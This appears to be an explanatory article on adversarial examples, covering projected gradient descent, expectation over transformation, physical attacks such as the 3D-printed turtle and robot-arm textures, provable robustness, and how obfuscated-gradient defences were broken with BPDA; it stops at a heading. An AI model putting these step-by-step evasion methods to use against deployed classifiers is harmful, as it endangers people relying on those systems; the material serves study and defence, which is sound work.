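# Empirically and Provably Robust Adversarial Examples, and the Defences They Were Tested Against

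## What does "robust" mean for an adversarial example, and what does "provable" add?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within stated limits, so that a neural network misclassifies it. The best-known examples are photographs. For instance, a network that correctly recognises a panda labels the same picture a gibbon after an attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice. Malware detectors, spam filters and voice assistants have the same weakness. Researchers still usually test on images, partly because pixel values vary continuously, so an attacker can apply calculus to them directly.

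Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they produced a nearly indistinguishable copy that the network misclassified. In one set of images, the network classified every altered copy as an ostrich. The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted perturbation. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls creating such inputs against an already trained model an "evasion attack".

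Much of what follows relies on two 2018 papers that share a lead author, Anish Athalye, and are often cited by the same short name. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok (2018) made adversarial examples that keep working when the angle, lighting or noise changes, including a 3D-printed turtle that a network classified as a rifle from most viewpoints. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) broke a series of published defences. Against the randomised defences, they used the same method that produced the turtle, expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises an average over random transformations.

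### From pixels to a class

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. It gives each class a score and answers with the highest-scoring class. Suppose a network gives "panda" a score of 5.1, "gibbon" 3.8 and every other class a lower score. The margin of panda over gibbon is 1.3, and an attacker who wants the answer "gibbon" has to push that margin below zero.

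*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of how such tiny changes can work, even against a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are n pixels, the weights have average size m, and the attacker changes each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score. Each pixel then adds εm on average, so the score rises by εmn. With 784 pixels (a small handwritten digit), weights of size 0.1 and changes of 0.1, the score rises by 7.84. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.28.

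Deliberate changes do more damage than random ones in real networks too. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero. They described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits, which matters for any method that relies on sampling.

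### What the attacker may do

A claim that a network resists attack means little unless it specifies which attacks. A threat model defines what an attacker knows and how far the input may change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without a threat model, nobody could disprove a defence's claims.

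An attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a limit on the distance between the original image and the altered one. An L-infinity limit of ε lets the attacker change every pixel value by at most ε. A common choice is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. An L2 limit restricts the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.031 gives an L2 distance of about 0.87. The same L2 limit would let the attacker change a single pixel by 87% of its range, which the L-infinity limit would forbid. Some papers, such as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's, divide L2 distances by the number of pixels, so L2 figures from different papers can be compared only after checking the scaling.

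These limits are an imperfect substitute for "looks the same to a person". A picture rotated by a few degrees looks the same but is far from the original in either distance. Carlini and colleagues concede that distance limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a network that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too.

A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and knows how any defence works. A black-box attacker has little or none of this information and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST calls the cases in between "gray-box", such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider could really do, but researchers mostly test defences in the white-box setting because it approximates the worst case and because security engineers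 have long assumed that a system's design will leak.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a class the attacker chose in advance, such as "rifle". Targeted attacks are harder to carry out. They are also more informative on datasets with many similar classes, where an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model mistake a German shepherd for a Dobermann, an error with little security significance. Robustness to untargeted attacks is harder for a defender to establish, because it requires ruling out every wrong class rather than just one.

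### How projected gradient descent searches

Most attacks in this literature derive from the idea of using the gradient of the network's loss to change the image. The loss is the measure of error used in training, and it is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Its gradient with respect to the image shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues' "fast gradient sign method" takes a single step of size ε in that direction for all pixels at once. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that this attack was designed to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation.

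Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. For an L-infinity limit it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the permitted set around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
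3. If any pixel has now moved more than ε from its original value, or has left the range from 0 to 1, set it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the "projection".
4. Repeat until the loss stops rising, then try again from other random starts.

In symbols, with S for the permitted set, Π for the projection onto it, L for the loss and y for the true class, one step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π_S( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) ).

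In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the target class and steps in the opposite direction to reduce the loss for that class.

Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD searches by restarting it 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at very similar loss values, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The results are decent evidence for this on the networks they examined, but don't prove it. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss that PGD had not found could exist.

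### Two things called robust

A robust model resists attack. Mądry and colleagues measured this by the highest loss that any permitted change to an input can cause. If that loss is small enough, no permitted change fools the network on that input. They trained networks to keep this worst-case loss low, in practice by running PGD on the training images and teaching the network to label the results correctly.

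Researchers usually can't compute the true worst case, so they report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack. Mądry and colleagues reported early figures of 89% on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 46% on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later attacked the CIFAR-10 defence at a limit of 0.031 and measured 47%, so the original estimate held up, which was unusual among the defences they examined.

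A robust adversarial example is something that belongs to the other side. It keeps fooling the network under further changes, such as rotation, noise or shifts in pixel intensity. Ordinary adversarial examples often do not. PGD tunes thousands of pixel values to one exact image, and when somebody prints that image and photographs it from a slightly different angle, the tuned values no longer reach the network as the attacker set them. Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok measured survival by adversariality, the share of randomly drawn transformations under which the network gives the example the attacker's target class. (Szegedy and colleagues had already called adversarial examples "relatively robust" in yet another sense, that an example made for one network often fools a different one.)

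"Robust" can therefore describe a success for either the defender or the attacker, and a paper may well use both senses on one page. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020; published at ICLR 2022) adds "provably" to the attacker's sense. It uses the term for a connected region of inputs, rather than a single image, that a verifier has shown to contain only adversarial examples. A verifier is a program that tries to prove properties of a network's output.

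### Four claims and the evidence for each

Comparing the possible claims is the easiest way to see what "provable" adds. In these claims, c(x) is the class the network gives to x, y is the true class, t is the attacker's target, S is the permitted set around the original image and R is some other region of inputs.

| | Claim | Logical form | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | The network misclassifies some point in the permitted set | There is an x′ in S with c(x′) ≠ y | One such point |
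| Empirically robust example | One altered input fools the network under most sampled transformations | For a random transformation τ, c(τ(x′)) = t with high probability | A large random sample of transformations |
| Provably robust example | The network misclassifies every point in a region | For every x′ in R, c(x′) ≠ y | A proof that covers all of R |
| Certified defence | The network classifies every point in the permitted set correctly | For every x′ in S, c(x′) = y | A proof that covers all of S |

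The ordinary attack is the easiest to verify, because the attacker supplies one image and anyone with the network can run it to check whether it is misclassified.

Empirical robustness is estimated by sampling. Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok made adversarial versions of 1,000 photographs, tried each under 1,000 random transformations and found a mean adversariality of 96.4%. For a single example with that success rate, 1,000 draws are enough to estimate the rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. But the rate is an average over one chosen distribution of transformations, and it doesn't show where the failures lie. They may be scattered across the range of transformations, or they may fill a region where the example never works. Dimitrov and colleagues found such regions in examples that scored well on average.

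A claim about every point in a region rules out such corners, but sampling cannot prove it. Checking every image is also infeasible, because if each of 784 pixels may take any of 17 grey levels (its own, and eight either way), there are more than 10⁹⁶⁴ permitted images. A verifier therefore analyses the whole region at once. For a region aimed at class t, it computes a lower bound on the margin of t over each rival class, valid for every input in the region. If all these bounds are positive, the network assigns class t to every point in the region.

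The certified defence has the same form, with the true class in place of the target. This is why researchers could attack networks with tools developed to protect them. However, each proof covers only one original image. Carlini and colleagues note that a certificate for a particular set of test images does not apply to images outside that set.

For a given image and permitted set, exactly one of the first and last claims in the table is true, so a single adversarial example disproves a claim of complete robustness. A failed attack does not prove robustness, and much of the trouble in this field came from treating failed attacks as support for a defence. A failed PGD run looks the same from the outside whether no adversarial example exists or the attack took too few steps, started in an unlucky place, or followed gradients that the defence had made useless (the "obfuscated gradients" of Athalye,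 Carlini and Wagner's title).

Carlini and colleagues illustrate the limits of random testing with a system that fails once in a billion trials. If it is tested a million times, the chance of seeing even one failure is just under 0.1%, so the tester will almost certainly report no failures. A gradient attack searches far more effectively, and when a strong one fails after real effort, it is reasonable to have more confidence in the defence. But this is not a proof, because a proof must cover every permitted input and the attack tried only a few thousand.

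Robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack can lower it and no attack can show that the true figure is as high as the reported one. Proofs give a lower bound. If an attack fools a network on 53 of 100 test images and a verifier certifies 30 of the others, the network is safe on between 30 and 47 images, since the status of the remaining 17 is unknown.

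A region containing only one adversarial image would satisfy the logical form of a provably robust adversarial example in the table, but it would be no more useful than an ordinary attack. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore require a "large" region, though their definition includes no minimum size. In their experiments on pixel intensities, they counted a region as a success only if it contained more than 1,000 distinct adversarial images.

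## Why did earlier robust adversarial examples rest on sampling rather than proof?

An attacker who sends a file straight to a classifier controls every pixel value the network receives, but loses that control when the picture is printed and put in front of a camera. The printer shifts the colours, the camera adds noise, and the camera's position determines how large the picture appears and at what angle. By 2017 researchers had several reliable attacks that worked on files sent directly, but it was unclear how much any of them mattered for pictures seen through a camera.

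The best-known earlier attacks were the fast gradient sign method, the L-BFGS attack used by Szegedy and colleagues and named after an optimisation routine, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that falls to zero once the target class has the highest score. All three adjust the pixels of one exact image.

### How early examples fared in front of a camera

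Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed clean and adversarial photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and ran the results through Inception v3, a standard classifier for the ImageNet photo collection. They used a "destruction rate" to measure how often this process undid the attack. Among images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, the destruction rate is the share that it classified correctly again after printing and photographing.

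With changes limited to 16 brightness steps out of 255, the destruction rate was 12.5% for the fast gradient sign method, 40.4% for a multi-step version of it (essentially PGD), and 72.2% for a multi-step attack that aimed at the class the network considered least likely. The multi-step attacks fooled the network more often on screen, but their examples were less likely to survive being photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suspected that these attacks exploit subtler patterns, which are easier to destroy. In another run, they kept only examples that had fooled the network on screen with at least 80% confidence. The destruction rates for the two multi-step attacks rose to 60.0% and 87.5%, so confidence on screen was evidently a poor guide to whether an example would survive.

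Their procedure also exposed the examples to little change in viewpoint. They pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, and software used QR codes in the corners to crop and straighten each picture before it went to the network.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of distance in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They printed adversarial stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to seeing a full-size sign from a few metres away. Against YOLO, a system that finds and labels objects in a scene, the destruction rate rose from 32% at the shorter distance to 86% at the longer one for multi-step examples, and from 51% to 93% for L-BFGS examples. However, fast-gradient examples made for a separate sign classifier worked better from further away, with their destruction rate falling from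 70% to 22%. An example seems to work best at one particular distance and weaken on either side of it.

These figures are rough, because YOLO found only 65% of the unaltered printed signs at half a metre and 28% at 1.5 metres. But they led Lu and colleagues to ask whether anyone could make an example that stays adversarial under most viewing conditions. If nobody could, they thought adversarial examples might have little practical importance.

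Purely digital attacks still fail in this way. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the printing experiment with a newer phone and found that printing distortions destroyed the fast-gradient and PGD perturbations. Attacks that computed their loss from the network's predictions on the photographed images survived, and in many cases reduced accuracy to zero.

### Optimising an average

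Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok answered the question about viewing conditions by moving those conditions inside the optimisation. An ordinary targeted attack on an image x looks for the altered image x′ that makes the target class t as probable as possible:

maximise log P(t | x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε.

P(t | x′) is the probability that the network gives to class t. Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the single image with a random transformation τ of it, drawn from a distribution T that the attacker chooses:

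maximise E[ log P(t | τ(x′)) ], subject to E[ d(τ(x′), τ(x)) ] < ε.

E stands for the average over transformations drawn from T. One transformation might rotate the picture by ten degrees and darken it slightly, and another might enlarge it and add noise.

The constraint changes along with the objective: the distance d now compares the two images after the transformation, as the classifier receives them, and the limit applies to the average of these distances. This matters most for three-dimensional objects, where the attacker alters the texture, the flat sheet of colours that wraps around the object's surface. Viewers never see that sheet directly, and a change to a patch that few views show adds little to the average.

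For d, they chose the straight-line distance in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances correspond roughly to equally noticeable differences in colour. A strict limit on the average would be awkward to enforce, because PGD's projection step relies on a simple rule for resetting each pixel, and no such rule exists for an average over countless views. They therefore used the Lagrangian form of the problem, as Carlini and Wagner had done for a single view. It replaces the limit with a price λ for each unit of visible change:

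maximise E[ log P(t | τ(x′)) − λ‖LAB(τ(x′)) − LAB(τ(x))‖₂ ].

A high λ keeps the changes faint. A low λ lets the attacker accept more visible changes in return for greater reliability.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, since T contains infinitely many transformations. But the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so a random sample gives an unbiased estimate. At each step the attacker draws k transformations τ₁, …, τₖ, works backwards through the network and through each transformation to find how x′ should change, and moves x′ in the mean direction:

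g = (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ′[ log P(t | τᵢ(x′)) − λ‖LAB(τᵢ(x′)) − LAB(τᵢ(x))‖₂ ].

The next step uses new draws, so the example can't come to depend on any particular one.

The logarithm in the objective penalises severe failures. Suppose one candidate gives the target class a probability of 99% at one angle and 1% at another, while a second candidate gives it 60% at both. Their average log-probabilities are −2.31 and −0.51, so the second scores higher under EOT. But a candidate can still fail at one angle and have the higher average. Suppose there are 100 equally likely angles, and one candidate gives the target class 95% at 99 of them and 0.1% at the last. It scores −0.12, while a candidate that gives 85% at all 100 scores −0.16. An attacker who maximises the average would choose the first, even though it fails at one angle and the second works at all of them.

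### From flat pictures to solid objects

For flat pictures, T covered the changes that printing and photographing might cause: scaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, slight lightening or darkening, noise, and any shift that keeps the picture in the frame. All of these transformations are easy to differentiate.

Solid objects need a renderer, a program that turns a shape, a texture and a camera position into an image. Standard renderers don't supply gradients. However, once the pose, camera and lighting are fixed, each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, such as the background colour. The rendered image of a texture x is therefore Mx + b, where the matrix M contains the weights and b contains the constants.

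Suppose a screen pixel takes 70% of its value from one texture pixel and 30% from its neighbour, and that brightening the screen pixel by one unit would raise the objective by 2. Brightening the first texture pixel by one unit then raises the objective by 1.4, and brightening the second raises it by 0.6. Multiplying the screen pixels' gradient by the transpose of M gives the gradient for all texture pixels at once. In any one pose, texture pixels on the hidden side of the object have zero gradient, so the attacker needs many poses just to colour the whole surface.

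Renderers already compute which point of the texture appears at each screen pixel, and Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok modified one to output this information. M and b change with every pose, so each new pose takes a lot of computation. The researchers averaged over batches of 40 poses and reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step, so each step had at least eight new poses.

### The turtle, the baseball and the simulated tests

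All their tests used Inception v3 and randomly chosen target classes. Besides the 1,000 flat photographs described earlier, they used ten digital models of solid objects, including a barrel, a sofa and a taxi. They made textures for 20 target classes per model and viewed each of the resulting 200 objects in 100 random poses. They also 3D-printed a turtle with the target class "rifle" and a baseball with the target class "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each. The network recognised unaltered prints of both every time.

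| Test | Target class (adversariality) | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat pictures, simulated | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 textured objects, simulated | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, photographed | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, photographed | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The adversariality of the simulated objects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the flat pictures. A long tail of objects did much worse than the mean. The simulated objects also needed changes that were far more visible, about a hundred times as large by per-pixel colour distance.

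When the network did not predict the target class, it often predicted a related one. The turtle's most common labels after "rifle" were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the network sometimes labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". The attack therefore caused misclassification more often than the adversariality figures suggest.

For the printed objects, they widened T to include camera noise, lighting that could halve or double the brightness, and errors in the printer's colours, which differed from one print to the next. But the camera distance in T varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance in their stop-sign test. The turtle is therefore better evidence about angle and lighting than about distance. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) later reversed some of the group's earlier scepticism in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* by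 making physical objects that fooled object detectors, although the perturbations had to be large.

EOT generally has to change the picture more when the distribution of transformations is broader, and for some distributions no change will work. If T replaced every pixel with a random value, for example, no attack could control the result.

### Rooms and robot arms

Speech recognition has a similar problem, because a recording that fools a system as a file must still fool it when a loudspeaker plays it in a room with echoes. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) applied EOT to Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser. The transformations came from a simulator that calculates how a room would alter a sound, given the room's dimensions, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and the reverberation time.

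They first optimised a recording to produce the attacker's sentence in one random simulated room. They then allowed slightly louder changes and counted an attempt as successful only if the recording worked in every room of a newly drawn set. An optional last stage made the changes quiet enough for louder sounds at nearby frequencies to mask them from a human listener.

Qin and colleagues tested 100 recordings in 100 simulated rooms that the optimisation had not used. Earlier attacks never succeeded in these rooms, but the new recordings made Lingvo transcribe the attacker's whole sentence correctly 63% to 65% of the time, or about 50% with the masking stage. Lingvo transcribed only 31% of ordinary sentences without error in the same rooms. However, the added robustness made the changes easier to hear, and listeners reported noise in 83% of the recordings from the masking stage, compared with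 6% of clean ones.

All of this took place in simulation, and Qin and colleagues said that their examples did not yet work fully over the air. Later in 2019, *Imperio* reported targeted examples that worked over the air against the speech recogniser Kaldi. Its algorithm also simulated varying rooms, and the attack could succeed in a room the attacker knew nothing about, even without a direct path between loudspeaker and microphone.

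EOT is still used against much newer systems. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They optimised the textures of the objects the arm had to pick up, using EOT to vary pose, viewpoint, distance, brightness and blur, and then 3D-printed the objects. In 100 trials per task, a real arm failed 66.8% to 67.6% of the time. With flat adversarial patches, it failed 40.8% to 50.8% of the time, or 49.8% to 56.6% when the patches were optimised with EOT. These rates include any failures that would have happened with ordinary objects, but the comparison suggests that both EOT and texturing the objects themselves help. Eight years after the turtle, the physical attack still failed in about a third of trials.

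### Why researchers stopped at sampling

None of this work proved anything about every view of an object or every room. Dimitrov and colleagues later described the work on the turtle and on speech as empirical and without guarantees. There were good reasons to leave proof aside at the time.

An attacker rarely needs a guarantee. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that their method, at its largest perturbation, would fool the network on about two thirds of printed images, so an attacker could cause many errors by printing enough of them. Attackers can also test their examples in advance and discard those that fail. A defender who claims safety has to rule out every failure, so an attack that works in 82 out of 100 photographs is more than enough to disprove the claim. The scientific dispute in 2017 didn't require a guarantee either. Lu and colleagues doubted that adversarial examples could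 survive ordinary changes of viewpoint, and a single turtle that usually stayed adversarial through such changes was enough to answer that doubt.

A proof also needs an exact mathematical description of the inputs it covers, and no such description exists for photographs of a printed turtle. Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok acknowledged that capturing the true distribution would require a perfect model of all the physics involved, and called their own model of rendering and photography crude. A proof based on a crude model might not hold for the real turtle. Sampling is less affected by this problem because researchers can photograph the real object and count how often the attack succeeds. Even purely digital rotations complicate a proof. Dimitrov and colleagues explain that limits on pixel values translate directly into the linear constraints their verifier accepts, while rotations need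 an extra tool, first published in 2019, to enclose all the resulting images in a region the verifier can handle.

Sampling was also practical for large networks. EOT only needs to run a network and compute gradients, which every machine learning library supports, and it worked on Inception v3 as released. Verifiers have to account for every input in a region at once, and in 2017 they could handle only a few hundred artificial neurons. That was far too few for Inception v3, which has more than 20 million weights and takes colour photographs as input.

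### An early proof about the nearest example

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did combine adversarial examples with a verifier that early. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, they set out to find how close existing attacks came to the smallest change that would work. Given an image, a distance δ and a target class, their verifier, Reluplex, either finds an input within δ of the image that receives the target class or proves that none exists.

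The search for the smallest δ works by repeated halving. Say a Carlini-Wagner attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.042. The smallest distance then lies between 0 and 0.042, so the researchers use Reluplex to check 0.021. If it proves that no example exists within that distance, the smallest distance lies between 0.021 and 0.042, and they check 0.0315 next. If it finds an example, that example's distance becomes the new upper limit. They stopped when the two limits were within 0.001 of each other.

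Their network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons and classified handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. For each of ten digits, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce each of the nine wrong classes. With the L-infinity distance, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches and timed out on the rest. In the finished cases, the smallest perturbation averaged 0.038 and the attack's averaged 0.042, so the attack was fairly close to optimal on average. In many individual cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than what the attack found, because the attack had started in an unhelpful direction and converged to the wrong point.

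They used the same method to examine Mądry and colleagues' defence, which trains a network on PGD examples. In the 35 cases where the search finished for both an ordinary network and a defended one, the defence raised the average smallest perturbation needed to fool the network from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. This increase held against all possible attacks, but only for those inputs and that tiny network. In seven of the 35 cases, the defended network was easier to fool.

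*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* uses Reluplex to prove that no input closer than δ to the original receives the target class. The adversarial example is a single point at the edge of that region, and the proof doesn't show that the points around it are misclassified too. The example is probably also fragile, because the smallest change that produces a new class leads to a point right beside the boundary between the classes, where a little noise or a slight rotation could easily undo the misclassification. A robust example needs to lie well inside the region that the network assigns to the wrong class, and a certificate for it has to show that every point around it lies there too.

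### What a thousand successes establish

Suppose an adversarial image fools the network under all of 1,000 random transformations. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds 0.003. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, since the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. With 100 trials, as for each simulated 3D object, the bound would be only about 3%, even if every trial succeeded.

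*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reported a 97% success rate against sign recognition in production cars, based on ten drives past the sign in each scenario. Even ten successes in ten drives would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% in that scenario.

A failure rate as low as 0.3% does not show how the failures are arranged. Suppose five properties of a view, such as angle, scale and brightness, vary independently and evenly over their ranges, and an adversarial example always fails when all five are in the top quarter. This corner contains 0.25⁵ of all the transformations, or just under 0.1%, so there is a 38% chance that 1,000 random draws would miss it completely. Yet it covers a quarter of each property's range, and anyone who tested views from it would see the example fail every time.

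A region of conditions where an adversarial example reliably fails matters more if a defender can choose the conditions. A defender who can set the camera angle, or decide how to process the image before classifying it, may need only one such region. If weather and traffic set the angle instead, the average success rate is roughly what the attacker cares about.

The bound also holds only for independent draws from the distribution that the tester sampled. The photographs of the turtle and baseball weren't drawn this way. Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok took them by walking around the objects and moving them up and down, so they declined to call the viewpoints random. If the turtle's 100 photographs had been random draws, 82 successes would imply a true rate between about 73% and 88%. Without random draws, that interval has no clear meaning, because another photographer might favour different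 angles. The photographs are still convincing evidence that the turtle works from many directions.

A mismatch between the sampled distribution and the real one can be large and hard to notice. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed adversarial patches to seven real objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and photographed each from about 300 positions on average. They compared the results with a common EOT-style shortcut, which warps a digital patch to fit the view and pastes it into an image of the scene. Overall, the shortcut predicted a success rate of 51.7%, and the real patches achieved 45.3%. But for views from within a metre and at an angle of more than 45 degrees, the shortcut predicted 59.9% and the real patches succeeded 0.19% of the time. A real patch seen from the side loses most of its pattern, while the pasted one still looks as though it faces the camera.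 The shortcut also underestimated the success rate for views from straight ahead, so the two errors largely cancelled out in the average. Taking more samples from the same simulation would have made the prediction more precise but would not have corrected these errors.

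## How were the defences that obfuscate gradients broken?

Some defences resist PGD only because they leave the attacker without useful gradients. By 2017 Papernot and colleagues were calling this "gradient masking". Such a defence makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing any. An attacker can often get around it, for instance by training a separate network for the same task, attacking that network, and submitting the resulting images to the defended one.

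Some networks learn to mask their gradients during training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and called the result "obfuscated gradients". They found three causes. Part of the defence may not be differentiable, so the gradient is missing or wrong ("shattered"). The defence may be random, so the gradient changes with every run ("stochastic"). Or the defence may require a computation so long that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows enormously ("vanishing" or "exploding").

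The researchers examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, leaving out two that came with proofs and one whose authors claimed only black-box security. Seven of the remaining nine relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly, under the threat model each defence's authors had chosen. Their study won a best paper award at the ICML conference later that year.

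### Shattered gradients

Many defences clean an image before the classifier receives it. If g is the cleaning step and f is the classifier, the defended network computes f(g(x)), and the chain rule gives its gradient as

∇ₓ f(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇f(g(x)).

The matrix J(x) gives how much each cleaned pixel changes when each original pixel changes. If the cleaning step rounds pixel values, for example, its output stays constant over short ranges of input values and then jumps. Within those ranges J(x) is zero, so the whole gradient is zero, however sensitive the classifier is.

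Suppose g rounds a single pixel's value, x, to the nearest 0.1, and the correct class wins by a margin of 0.45 − g(x). The pixel starts at 0.42, which rounds to 0.4, so the correct class wins by 0.05. The attacker may change the pixel by at most 0.05. Raising it to 0.43 or 0.44 doesn't change the rounded value, so the true gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. But the attacker can flip the class by raising the pixel to 0.47, which rounds to 0.5 and makes the margin −0.05.

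The attack that finds this point is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get the scores, but computes the gradient as though g were a similar, smooth function. Here the natural substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, because rounding leaves values roughly where they were. The identity has a slope of 1, so the estimated gradient of the margin is −1, and the attacker raises the pixel by the full 0.05. In general the estimate is

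∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(g(x)),

which is the ordinary gradient of the undefended classifier, taken at the cleaned image. Researchers already used the same trick, under the name "straight-through estimator", to train networks with non-differentiable parts.

The estimated slope of 1 is wrong at almost every point, since the true slope of the rounding function there is 0. The estimate is about right over longer distances, because the rounded value rises from 0.4 to 0.8 when the pixel does. BPDA can therefore work, but it tends to need more steps than an ordinary attack.

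The attacker has to keep the real defence in the forward pass. Suppose the classifier chose the correct class only when a pixel was below 0.42, the pixel started at 0.38, and the attacker wanted the smallest change that works. Without the rounding step, the attack would stop at 0.43 and appear to have succeeded, but the real defence would round 0.43 down to 0.4 and the classifier would still choose the correct class. With the rounding step, the attacker would see that 0.43 fails and continue to 0.46. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that using the smooth substitute in both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective against one of the nine defences and did not work at all against another.

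#### Thermometer encoding

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. In a ten-level code, digit k is 1 if the value is greater than k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They wanted to disrupt the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues said lets many tiny pixel changes add up to a large effect.

Ordinary gradient descent can't search over such codes, so Buckman and colleagues designed their own attack. A network with thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against this attack at an L-infinity limit of 0.031. When they also trained the network on examples produced by the attack, accuracy rose to about 80%, compared with the 46% that Mądry and colleagues had reported without the encoding.

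For the backward pass, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced each digit with a ramp:

ramp for digit k = min( max(x − k/10, 0), 1 ).

For a value of 0.66, the ramp is 0.56 at the first level, 0.06 at the sixth and 0 from the seventh onwards. Rounding these numbers up reproduces the code. (The formula in their paper rounds down, which is evidently a slip, because it would turn every digit of 0.66 into 0.) The first six ramps each have a slope of 1 at this value, so the estimated gradient for the pixel is the sum of the network's gradients for those six digits.

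With this change, the attack reduced accuracy to 1% at a limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. The accuracy of the network that Buckman and colleagues had also trained on adversarial examples fell from 80% to 30%, below that of Mądry and colleagues' network, which used no encoding. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the training examples, which came from a comparatively weak attack and so did not prepare the network for a stronger one.

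#### Input transformations

Guo, Rana and colleagues tested five ways to clean a photograph. They cropped and rescaled it, reduced the number of colour shades, compressed it as a JPEG, deleted random pixels and filled the gaps smoothly ("total variance minimization"), or rebuilt it from small patches of clean images ("quilting"). On ImageNet photographs, the best method kept accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack they tried.

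Reducing the number of shades is the one-pixel rounding example on a larger scale. BPDA with the identity function defeated both this defence and JPEG compression. Cropping is differentiable but random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random crops. Quilting and total variance minimization are random and non-differentiable, so the attackers drew several random versions, estimated a gradient for each with BPDA, and averaged the results. These attacks always produced the class the attackers wanted and reduced accuracy to 0%, even at the smallest limit Guo and colleagues had considered.

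The defence's authors replied that it may be stronger against a gray-box attacker, who doesn't know exactly how the quilting works. That is plausible, since the published attack needed to run the real quilting process at every step, but that attack doesn't test the gray-box case. A defender who relied on this secrecy would need to maintain it for as long as the system is in use.

#### Local intrinsic dimensionality

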